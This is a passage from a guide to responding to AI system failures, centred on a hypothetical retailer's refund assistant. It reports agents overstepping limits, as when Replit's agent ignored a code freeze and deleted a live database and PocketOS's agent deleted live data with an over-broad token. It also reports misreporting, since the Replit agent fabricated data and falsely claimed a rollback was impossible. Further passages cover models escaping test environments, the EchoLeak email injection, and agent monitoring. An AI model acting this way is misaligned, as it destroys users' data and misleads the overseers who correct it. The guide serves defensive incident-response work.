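| Shut down the assistant | Minutes | 20,000 questions a day go to staff or get no answer | Payments already in the queue |

The best choice depends on how the harm reaches people. For the boots refund, removing the permission to pay stops the loss and leaves more than 19,000 other conversations a day unaffected. It doesn't correct the wrong refund deadline, because that harm comes from the text of the replies. For that, staff could restore the longer system prompt and have ordinary software answer every question about return deadlines with a fixed paragraph from the current policy.

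If nobody knows the cause, the team should start with a broad measure and narrow it as evidence comes in. A narrow block based on a wrong guess lets the harm continue while the team believes the harm has stopped.

Human approval works only if the reviewer has information independent of the model. If the screen shows the model's summary, "ordered 4 November, within 30 days", a busy clerk will approve the boots refund. The screen should show the order date straight from the database, with the month spelled out. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct requests in a row also tend to stop reading them, so the retailer should occasionally insert an invalid one as a test.

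### Why isolating a machine or resetting a password may not help

Disconnecting a server or resetting a password would not stop the assistant from repeating the mistake behind the boots refund. Disconnecting an infected laptop stops malware from spreading, and changing a stolen password locks out the thief, but both measures work by separating an intruder from the system, and the boots refund involved no intruder. Every server that runs the assistant uses the same prompt, index and model, so if staff disconnect one, its customers move to another that makes the same mistakes. The assistant's account also pays refunds with its own valid credentials, so after a reset the software would receive the new password and carry on.

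Staff can stop the payments by removing the account's permission in the payment system itself. Deleting the refund tool from the assistant's instructions is less reliable, because another copy of the software may still have access. After removing the permission, staff should attempt a small test refund to confirm that the payment system rejects it.

Some effects outlast a full shutdown. The false note about the boots order, a help article based on a wrong reply, or a document with a hidden instruction would affect customers again as soon as the assistant restarted. Traditional measures are still necessary when an attacker has stolen a credential or broken into a server, and sometimes the team will need both kinds.

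### Saving evidence before changing anything

Containment can destroy evidence. Resetting the assistant's memory deletes the note with the wrong date, and rebuilding the index overwrites the passages the model received. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies first, including the state of the document database and, where possible, the model's weights. Microsoft, however, tells responders to stop the harm before they investigate.

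These recommendations conflict only if copying takes a long time. The retailer's engineers can write a script in advance that copies the prompt, guardrail settings, permissions, memory notes and index, and suspends the automatic deletion of traces. If the script finishes in two minutes, it can run before nearly any containment measure. If money is leaving the account rapidly, the engineer should first remove the permission to pay, which destroys nothing, and then copy the rest.

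In general, the team should disable things instead of deleting them. It should record the exact time of each action, or investigators may later mistake an effect of containment for part of the failure. The assistant's account must have no access to the copies. The lead should also ask the provider to preserve its records.

### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides the response to an AI failure into three stages because a change to a model's behaviour is harder to verify than an ordinary patch.

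The first stage, which Microsoft calls "stop the bleed", aims to reduce active harm within an hour. Responders block inputs known to cause trouble, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, in the second stage, they look for wider patterns and extend the protection to thousands of related items, which requires automation. The third stage fixes the source, for example by adjusting the model or retraining a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories such as safe and harmful). This stage has no deadline because the first two have already limited the harm. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful in an emergency but ineffective as a permanent defence, because attackers adapt.

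After each stage, a watch period of closer monitoring shows whether the improvement lasts under varied conditions.

The time limits come from the experience of a company with large response teams and its own models, but they are still useful targets for the retailer, which can switch off refunds within minutes. Microsoft describes the second stage as strengthening protection. When a malfunctioning assistant has been making wrong decisions for weeks, the retailer also has to use those 24 hours to find the people the assistant has already harmed.

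Microsoft also advises managers to protect the responders. Someone who investigates harmful outputs may have to read graphic, violent or exploitative material for days. This is more distressing than reading firewall logs and can impair judgement. Managers should discuss this with the team before a crisis and then arrange breaks, structured handovers, coaching and support from colleagues. Some teams use visual-spatial activities as breaks, an idea with some experimental support. In 2009 Emily Holmes and colleagues found that people who played Tetris after watching a distressing film had fewer flashbacks over the following week.

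The refund team will rarely need such measures, but customers sometimes write about debt or suicide. Software can group near-identical messages so that a responder reads one instead of forty.

### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. SFist (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted Lemkin's live database and that, by Lemkin's account, it also fabricated reports and user data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent described its actions as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked".

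The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a 19 July post reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to Fortune (2025), the recovery was manual, and Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known which recovery options existed.

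Which of these is true makes little difference to a responder. A language model answers questions about its own actions the way it writes everything else, by producing plausible text. It has no dependable record of the calculations behind an earlier step, and "panicked" is what a person might write after such a mistake. The agent's confession sounded frank, but it was no better as evidence than its false statement about the rollback. The dependable evidence was in the database logs and the backup system. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer about the rollback, the data might have stayed lost even though a working copy existed.

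Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company's new safeguards include automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. All of these limit what the agent can do without relying on it to obey an instruction such as a code freeze.

A similar case in April 2026 shows how little time there may be to react. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but allowed any operation, and that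 Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data but later restored it. People can be wrong about recovery too. Railway also applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. No human team can respond in nine seconds, but a two-day delay gives staff time to cancel a deletion.

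### Automated response and the AIR study

Software can react faster than people. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that makes an agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in plain English, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident, and a remedy that lists what to do about it. One example rule applies to a tool that runs code. If a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed.

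After each tool call, the agent checks that tool's rules against its recent actions and the current state of its environment. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons the original task. It then writes a new guardrail rule to check its future plans and block similar actions.

The researchers gave risky tasks to three agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged the outcomes by hand. One agent wrote code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. The table totals the published results for each category, counting only tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

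| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Repetition prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 for which repair was possible | 535 (94%) |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

For a company, the most important result is that the researchers attempted repairs in only 122 of the 567 coding incidents. They left the other 445, almost four in five, because those types of incident were irreversible. The system checks for an incident after the tool has acted, so it could detect a deletion like the one at PocketOS but could not prevent the first such deletion.

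On average, detection took 7 to 12 seconds and the remedy took another 11 to 26. Writing the new guardrail rule took 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also slowed harmless tasks by 40% to 44%, although Xiao and colleagues suggest that running a smaller model in parallel could reduce the delay.

The system raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks. By the same rule of thumb for samples without errors, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, which at 500 refunds a day would interrupt up to 18 valid ones. The browser agent also failed to complete 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for unrelated reasons, so some of those runs were weak tests for false alarms. The researchers did not report false alarms for the code agent.

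The main results come from rules that the researchers wrote after reading the test sets' descriptions of each risk. A company writing rules for failures it has not yet seen would probably do worse. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from examples, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Most of the tests also began with a risky task, so they provide little evidence about an agent that breaks a rule during ordinary work, as Replit's did.

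The design also relies on the agent that caused the incident to decide whether one has happened and to perform the repair, a weakness that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest handing uncertain cases to a person, but Replit's agent gave its false answer about the rollback without any sign of doubt. The retailer could use this kind of system for quick, reversible steps, such as holding a suspicious refund, provided separate software verifies the result.

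### What the published guides add

CoSAI's main contribution is to match containment to the design of the system. For a plain chatbot, it suggests stricter input checks and a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. For a system with memory, it adds resetting the memory and separating sessions. If the model retrieves documents, responders should quarantine the source, and if it has tools, responders should disable them. The refund assistant has all these parts, so it would need a combination of these measures.

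CoSAI lists drift, bias and harmful outputs among the types of AI incident, and tells organisations to keep playbooks for bias and drift. But all six of its sample playbooks and all five of its case studies concern attacks. CoSAI also asks staff to confirm during triage that they have a security incident. The wrong refund deadline would not qualify, and the triage procedure doesn't specify what should happen next.

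OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws, published an incident response guide for generative AI in 2025. Like CoSAI's framework, it is mainly for security teams, so it is more relevant to a refund that an attacker obtained with a hidden instruction than to one the model paid because it misread a date.

Japan's AI safety institute covers malfunction more directly, since it starts from anomalies in an AI system's behaviour, whatever their cause. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) proposes judging a system's readiness for incidents by two properties. Observability is the ability to see the inputs and outputs of each component, so that staff can quickly locate a failure. Controllability is the ability to stop only the affected component while people take over its work. At the retailer, controllability would mean switching off the system's refunds but not its answers, and having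 clerks ready to process the refunds.

Both properties are necessary. If staff can see that the refund tool is failing but can only shut down everything, they may hesitate too long. Nimura also wants companies to share descriptions of their AI components in a common format and to warn one another of faults, because a problem in a widely used model can affect many deployers at once. The framework is conceptual, though, and Nimura gives no results from companies that have used it. It also deals more with the AI system's readiness than with the organisation's.

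NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices for control incidents after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson. Two practices cover preparation through technical controls and through trained staff with reporting channels. Two more cover detection by monitoring agents and protecting the monitors themselves. During a response, organisations should preserve evidence and shut down the unwanted activity, then verify and strengthen containment before restarting. The last three practices concern telling affected parties, the government and the public.

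The agencies assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and incorrect settings. They therefore recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, allowing network connections only to approved addresses, and using infrastructure that staff discard after one task. Operators should also look for places where an agent could leave a copy of itself or contact other agents unobserved. Johnson reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to supervise an agent. But Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies do almost exactly that, because their systems produce too much data for people to read.

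The agencies wrote the practices mainly for developers and testers, but the NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. Limiting permissions and being able to stop the agent quickly are just as useful for the refund assistant, but searching for hidden copies of the model would be excessive. The practices focus on agents' actions, so they help little with an assistant that only writes wrong answers.

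None of these guides explains in any detail how to find and correct thousands of past decisions. For the retailer, this will often be the largest part of the work.

### A playbook for wrongly issued refunds

The retailer uses this playbook when improper refunds with one apparent cause reach $1,000, when three similar ones occur within a week, or when the payment system suspends the assistant's account.

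| When | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | Incident lead | Declare the incident, start a written log, and name one person to speak to the provider |
| First 10 minutes | Engineer on call | Run the evidence script, then remove the permission to pay. Reverse the order if money is leaving fast |
| By 20 minutes | Engineer on call | Attempt a test refund to confirm the block, and hold queued payments |
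| By 40 minutes | Product owner | Send refund requests to clerks, and replace the assistant's answers about refunds with a fixed text |
| By 60 minutes | Incident lead | Score the severity, and call the lawyer and any senior managers that the level requires |
| First day | Data analyst | Use ordinary code to recheck every refund decision, paid or refused, back to the last period without errors |
| First day | Refund clerks | Read the doubtful cases, plus 200 random cases that the code accepted |
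| First day | Lawyer and product owner | Decide how to treat each group of customers |
| First week | Refund clerks | Pay customers who received a wrong refusal, starting with those who lost most, and write to them |
| First week | Engineer | Correct the accounts, memory notes and any articles based on wrong replies |
| First week | Second clerk | Check 50 of the corrections independently |
| First week | Lead and product owner | Restart refunds with human approval for all of them, then gradually raise the amount that needs none |

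The recheck must include refusals, because the date error behind the boots refund can also cause the model to refuse valid refunds. If another customer ordered on 4 November, the order system would write 11/04/2026, and the model might read that as 11 April and refuse the refund. This customer wouldn't appear in the payment ledger.

Code can't always decide whether a refund was right, because the deadline depends on whether the goods were faulty, and customers explain that in their own words. But the age of the order on the day of the request settles most cases:

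| Age of the order | Refund paid | Refund refused |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Within the deadline | Probably wrong |
| 31 to 60 days | Right only if the goods were faulty | Wrong if the goods were faulty |
| Over 60 days | Wrong | Right |

Suppose the assistant paid 6,000 refunds and refused 1,200 during a 12-day fault. If 240 of the payments and 150 of the refusals fall in the middle row, clerks have to read 390 conversations. At three minutes each, this takes about 20 hours, so three people can finish within a day. The random cases in the playbook are meant to catch errors that don't show up in the dates, such as a refund for the wrong amount.

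To find the start date, the analyst should search backwards until two full weeks contain no similar errors. If engineers suspect a prompt edit on 9 November, the analyst should still check earlier dates, because the suspicion may be wrong.

The retailer has to decide whether to ask customers to return refunds they weren't owed. Sixty such refunds of $80 come to $4,800. Reclaiming $80 from an honest customer could use up staff time and goodwill worth more than the refund, so the retailer would usually do better to write it off. It should treat customers who deliberately tricked the assistant as separate cases.

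Clerks should send corrections from a fixed template, because a correction written by the assistant may also be wrong. For each case, the retailer should record the original decision, the correct one, and how it responded, so that a customer who calls a month later gets a consistent answer.

### Rehearsing the playbook

CoSAI recommends that staff from several departments meet every quarter to talk through a hypothetical incident, of a different type each time. It also recommends technical drills in analysing logs, containing a failure and restoring the system. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Discussions and role-plays cost little and quickly reveal disagreements, such as over who may stop refunds, but they can't reveal that the script for saving evidence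 no longer works.

Nimura favours technical drills that recreate real incidents, because repeating the pre-launch tests is not enough. The retailer could use a test copy of the assistant with invented customers and plant 50 wrong decisions, including 20 wrong refusals, among several thousand correct ones. The organisers would tell nobody on the response team what the fault is. At least one drill a year should start at an inconvenient hour, with the usual incident lead unavailable.

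The organisers should record:

- the time from the first planted error to the declaration of an incident, and from there to a confirmed stop of payments
- the number of wrong refunds paid after the declaration
- whether the team saved the prompt, index and memory notes before changing them
- how long the provider's contact took to answer
- how many planted errors the team found, and how many correct decisions it wrongly reversed
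- how long it took to restore the database from a backup that the assistant's account can't reach

Finding 41 of the 50 planted errors is a success rate of 82%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A change from 41 to 44 in the next drill would be weak evidence of progress. Response times are easier to interpret. If stopping the payments took 50 minutes because three people each thought another had to approve it, the retailer can rewrite the approval step in the playbook the same afternoon.

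Nimura's definition of readiness includes being able to explain afterwards why the team acted as it did. To test this, the organisers can give the incident log to an employee who took no part in the drill and ask why the team made each containment decision. If that employee can't tell why the team removed the assistant's permission to make payments but left it running, the log lacks the detail needed for a real investigation.

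## Errors that do not repeat: finding the cause and proving the fix

Once the harm has stopped, engineers have to find the cause. But if they resend the boots customer's message to the assistant, it will probably read the order date correctly and refuse the refund.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives every candidate token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

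probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here z is the score, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all candidates. Suppose that when the model writes the date of the boots order, "11" (for 11 April) scores 3.7 points higher than "4" (for 4 November), and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "4" in 2.4% of runs. At the assistant's setting of 0.7, it writes "4" in 0.5% of runs, or one in 200. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

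Rounding can change the scores themselves. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip that calculates (a + b) + (c + d) for a request on its own, but a + b + c + d when three others share the batch. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The differences are tiny and would rarely close a gap of 3.7 points, but a long reply usually contains a few places where two tokens are almost tied. If rounding changes which token the model writes there, everything after it can change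 too.

The model may also receive different input even when the customer's message is the same. An engineer who types the question into a new chat leaves out the earlier conversation and the assistant's memory notes. Staff may have rebuilt the index since the failure, or the order lookup may have timed out the first time.

The provider may also have changed the model or its servers without telling anyone. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that makes output repeatable, but they guarantee this only if the hardware, software version and number format stay the same.

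### An experiment at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured how much a model's replies still vary when random token sampling is turned off. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

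The researchers found that replies varied because the order in which the model adds numbers can change with the batch size. An identical batch gives an identical result every time, but a customer can't control which other requests are in the batch. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the researchers found that this plays no part when a language model generates text. When they switched to batch-invariant calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same, but the model ran slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 after an improvement.

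Developers of open-source serving software adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making output repeatable slowed the program SGLang by 34% on average. LMSYS also added a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that output can repeat at temperatures above 0. It recommended this mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output slowed every other request in its batch and cut the server's total output by 56%.

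Making answers repeatable now slows a model less than it did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes batch-invariant calculations with minimal loss of speed. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept most of the fast calculations and fixed only the choices that depended on the batch. With their method, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. They also found that a change in server load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's repeatable mode is still in beta.

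The retailer could use these modes if it ran an open model itself. Customers of a hosted model usually can't switch them on, and *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that some leading models don't even accept a temperature setting.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. If the model scores the 30-day deadline highest for a particular wording of a question, a repeatable system will give the wrong deadline to every customer who uses that wording. The variation in the Feynman experiment did no harm because both birthplaces were correct. Repeatability mainly helps investigators, because any difference between two runs must come from something they changed. But it can also mislead them, because a thousand identical runs provide no more information than one, and a customer who words the question slightly differently may get another answer.

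### How many runs it takes to see the fault

If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, one run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing the fault in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
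| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

An engineer who replays the boots trace 100 times will therefore probably never see the model misread the date. The cost of the necessary 598 runs depends on the agent and the task. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) ran 7,605 tests of simple agents for $227, or three cents each. At that price, 598 runs would cost $18. For a complex task on a leading model, Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 a run, so the same investigation would cost $3,000 to $9,000.

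Choosing the right input reduces the number of runs needed to reproduce an error more than anything else does. The wrong refund deadline appears in one of every 200 replies, but in one of every ten replies about faulty goods. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, engineers need 598 runs if they replay random questions and 29 if they replay questions about faulty goods.

If 598 runs show nothing, the fault may be rarer than the engineers thought, or the replay may differ from the original conditions.

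### Replaying the trace with one change at a time

To replay the boots refund, engineers load the stored prompt, passages, settings and tool results into a test copy of the assistant. A dummy refund tool records each request without paying anyone. The engineers should first run the trace unchanged, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any fix.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often a failed run succeeds when it is replayed without a fix. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, with traps such as an outdated compensation policy, and collected 62 runs in which small models had failed reliably. For each run, they restored the system to a random step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time with nothing corrected. An engineer who changed the prompt and then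 saw a similar success rate could easily and wrongly credit the change.

A replay can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result of a task, and the test involved no language model, so its practical importance is uncertain. Still, the retailer should compare its replays with the original trace as well as with each other.

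With a failure rate for the unchanged trace, engineers can replace one component at a time. These illustrative results come from 2,000 runs of each version:

| Component changed | New version | Misread dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original trace | 10 |
| Model | The provider's previous version | 13 |
| System prompt | The version before SP-42 | 8 |
| Documents | The same passages in reverse order | 11 |
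| Tool result | "11 April 2026" instead of 04/11/2026 | 0 |
| Settings | Temperature 0 | 0 |

The model, prompt and documents make no clear difference. Spelling out the month removes the error, which supports the suspicion that the date format caused it. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the error only from this trace. If the assistant scores the wrong reading of another date highest, it will now misread that date every time.

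Smaller tests would have been hard to interpret. If engineers had run each version 600 times and seen three failures from one and none from the other, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four. They should also try the customer's request in several wordings, such as "can I send these back?", because some faults depend on a single phrase.

When an agent takes many steps, investigators also need to know which step went wrong, because the payment often results from an earlier decision. Shah's method makes the agent decide again at each step and records how often the outcome changes. The last step at which a new decision still prevents the failure is the most likely place to intervene.

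Language models can suggest which step caused a failure. In earlier tests that Shah cites, models reading a transcript picked the right step only about 14% of the time. Newer models did much better when Canale and Soulis asked them to propose repairs and scored each repair by replay. The best of the 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points over an unchanged replay. But when the researchers asked one model about the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. One model's plausible correction to a refund amount reduced successes from three in five to none. Engineers should treat these diagnoses as hypotheses and test them by replay.

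### Two small changes that fail together

Testing one component at a time can mislead investigators when a failure needs two causes. Suppose the index still holds last year's returns policy, which allowed 30 days for all goods, alongside the current one. The old system prompt told the assistant to follow the newer policy if two disagreed, but the employee who shortened the prompt deleted that line. Engineers run 1,000 stored questions about faulty goods with each combination and count the wrong deadlines:

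| | Old prompt | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 0 | 2 |
| Both policies in the index | 3 | 100 |

Either change alone adds two or three errors, which could be chance. The two together add 100, whereas their separate effects sum to about five.

An investigator's conclusion depends on whether the test starts with the healthy system or the broken one. In the healthy system, the prompt change alone adds 2 errors and the old policy alone adds 3, so both seem harmless. In the broken system, restoring the prompt removes 97 errors and deleting the old policy removes 98, so each seems to be the whole cause. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. The prompt's share is the average of 2 and 97, or 49.5 errors, and the old policy's is the average of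 3 and 98, or 50.5, which together account for all 100. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers.

The retailer should correct both. If it only restores the prompt, about three customers a day may still get the wrong deadline, and the next edit could make the old policy harmful again. In a real failure that followed this pattern, Anthropic found that its 100-word limit on Claude's replies, combined with other prompt changes, made Claude worse at coding.

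Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Five components with two versions each have 32 combinations, and running each one 1,000 times at three cents a run would cost about $960. Engineers can usually start with whatever the change log shows had changed shortly before the failure, and anything that interacts with it.

### A framework for contributing factors

Investigators also need a way to think of causes to test. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other industries that treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They group the causes of an agent's failure into three types, which fit the wrong deadline as follows:

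| Type of factor | What it covers | In the wrong-deadline case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | The shortened prompt no longer deals with conflicting policies |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The index holds an outdated policy |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model overlooks the current policy or treats the old one as valid |

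Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other factors make them more likely. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible mistakes in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

They applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The system factor was the surrounding software's failure to filter the email, and the contextual factor was the attacker's text in the inbox. The cognitive error was unclear, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators couldn't determine which from public reports. They would need the prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to the defences.

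The framework is a useful checklist for producing hypotheses, but it doesn't test them. It also has no separate category for the deployer's management, although the aviation method it draws on has one. At the retailer, perhaps nobody was responsible for removing old policies, and no prompt or model setting would reveal that. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

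### When to close a case without a single cause

Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect, and that responders shouldn't stall until they are certain. In the wrong-deadline case, engineers may never learn why the model preferred the old policy, since they can't inspect the provider's model. The retailer can still close the case if:

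- it has corrected the harm to customers
- replays show that removing the known factors reduces the failure rate below a limit set in advance
- the repair has passed its tests and its watch period
- the report lists the remaining explanations, and says what new evidence would reopen the case

A failure that stops by itself doesn't meet these conditions. The provider may have fixed a fault on its servers, or it may have moved the retailer's traffic temporarily, in which case the error could return the following week. The retailer should ask the provider for its change records and keep the case open. It should wait longer for an explanation before closing the case if the failure could injure someone.

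### How many clean runs prove a fix

Suppose the engineers delete the old policy, restore the missing line in the prompt, and see no wrong deadlines in n runs. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives the familiar rule of thumb for samples without errors:

p ≈ 3/n

The 1,000 clean runs in the earlier table show only that the error rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The retailer needs about 3,000 clean runs to claim a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to claim one below 0.01%. Customers ask about faulty goods 1,000 times a day, so even a 0.1% error rate would mean one wrong deadline a day.

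A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need 4,700 runs with no more than one failure. They should choose the number of runs beforehand. If the true rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A team that makes ten useless adjustments and tests each one with a new batch has a 40% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures.

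The formula also assumes independent runs. Thirty questions repeated 100 times each make 3,000 runs, but if the fault depends on wording, they test only 30 wordings. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of repeats per question, and r measures how similar the results for the same question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if r is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs give only as much information as about 275 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The same problem arises when a model writes fifty versions of a question from one example. The retailer can avoid it by using questions from 3,000 different customers, about three days' worth of its stored traces.

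### What else the fix has changed

A successful repair can cause new errors. Anthropic introduced its harmful length limit to correct Claude's tendency to write too much. Similarly, if an engineer adds "Customers have 60 days to return faulty goods" to the prompt, the assistant may start offering 60 days for unwanted goods too. The tests therefore need questions the new rule covers, similar questions it doesn't cover, and a sample of questions on unrelated subjects.

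Bhardwaj suggests comparing how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds, using software that reduces each trace to a short list of numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this comparison detected 86% of the changes that pass-or-fail tests missed. But a changed pattern isn't necessarily worse. If the assistant now looks up every order twice, someone still has to decide whether the second lookup is a useful check or an unnecessary delay.

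### Setting a watch period

Laboratory tests can't cover everything customers do, so the retailer also needs to monitor the repaired assistant in live use for a period. That period should start only after the temporary measures end. If ordinary software still answers every question about deadlines with a prewritten paragraph, a week without errors isn't evidence that the model's repair worked. The retailer could first remove the paragraph for 10% of customers, then for everyone.

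The length of the watch depends on how many relevant cases occur. The assistant answers about 7,000 questions on faulty goods in a week, and code can search all the replies for the wrong deadline. If the search finds no more than two errors, the retailer can still claim an error rate below 0.1%. If it finds three, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.11%, so the watch should continue.

Collecting enough cases takes longer for the boots fault, because the model can misread only some dates. The date 04/25 can only mean April 25, and 04/04 is the same either way. That leaves 132 ambiguous dates in a year, or 36%. If the assistant makes 600 refund decisions a day, about 217 involve an ambiguous date, so collecting 3,000 of those takes two weeks.

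The period should also include events that could bring the fault back, such as a weekend, an index rebuild and the next prompt edit. If the provider releases a new model on day ten, the count should restart.

### Turning the incident into a permanent test

After the watch period, the retailer should keep the questions that revealed the fault, without customers' personal details, and rerun them whenever someone changes the model, prompt or index. Bhardwaj proposes that such tests return pass, fail or inconclusive, where inconclusive means the software needs more runs to decide. To save money, the software can check the results after each run and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using thresholds that allow for the repeated checks. Stopping early in this way reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

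Before relying on a new test, engineers should confirm that it fails when the fault is present. They can put the old policy back into a test index, use the shortened prompt and run the test. If the error occurs on 10% of questions, a test with 50 questions has a 99.5% chance of catching it. A test with 50 questions would have only a 22% chance of catching the misread boots date.

A better test for that fault is to make the order system write the month as a word, then have ordinary code reject any order lookup with an all-number date. This check gives the same result every time, so one run is enough.

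## Whom to tell, and by when

A legal deadline for reporting an incident can pass long before engineers finish replaying traces and monitoring the repair, so the retailer's lawyer has to work out on the first day which deadlines apply. That depends on whether the failure exposed personal data, how the law classifies the assistant, and who developed the model.

### Why breach rules miss many AI failures

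The best-known reporting duties concern personal data. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An employee who emails an invoice to the wrong customer has caused a breach, even though there was no intruder. But the wrong refund deadline involves no security failure affecting personal data, so the retailer could misinform 100 customers a day for a year without having a breach to report.

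American breach laws are usually narrower. California's law covers a name combined with details such as a Social Security number or medical information, so a leaked home address wouldn't normally trigger it.

In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. The unintentional incidents it lists include unauthorised decisions, data drift, discrimination and user error, all of which can hurt people without exposing any records. Newer AI laws cover some of these failures, but mainly when the harm is severe or the model is very large.

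### The main duties on 6 December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
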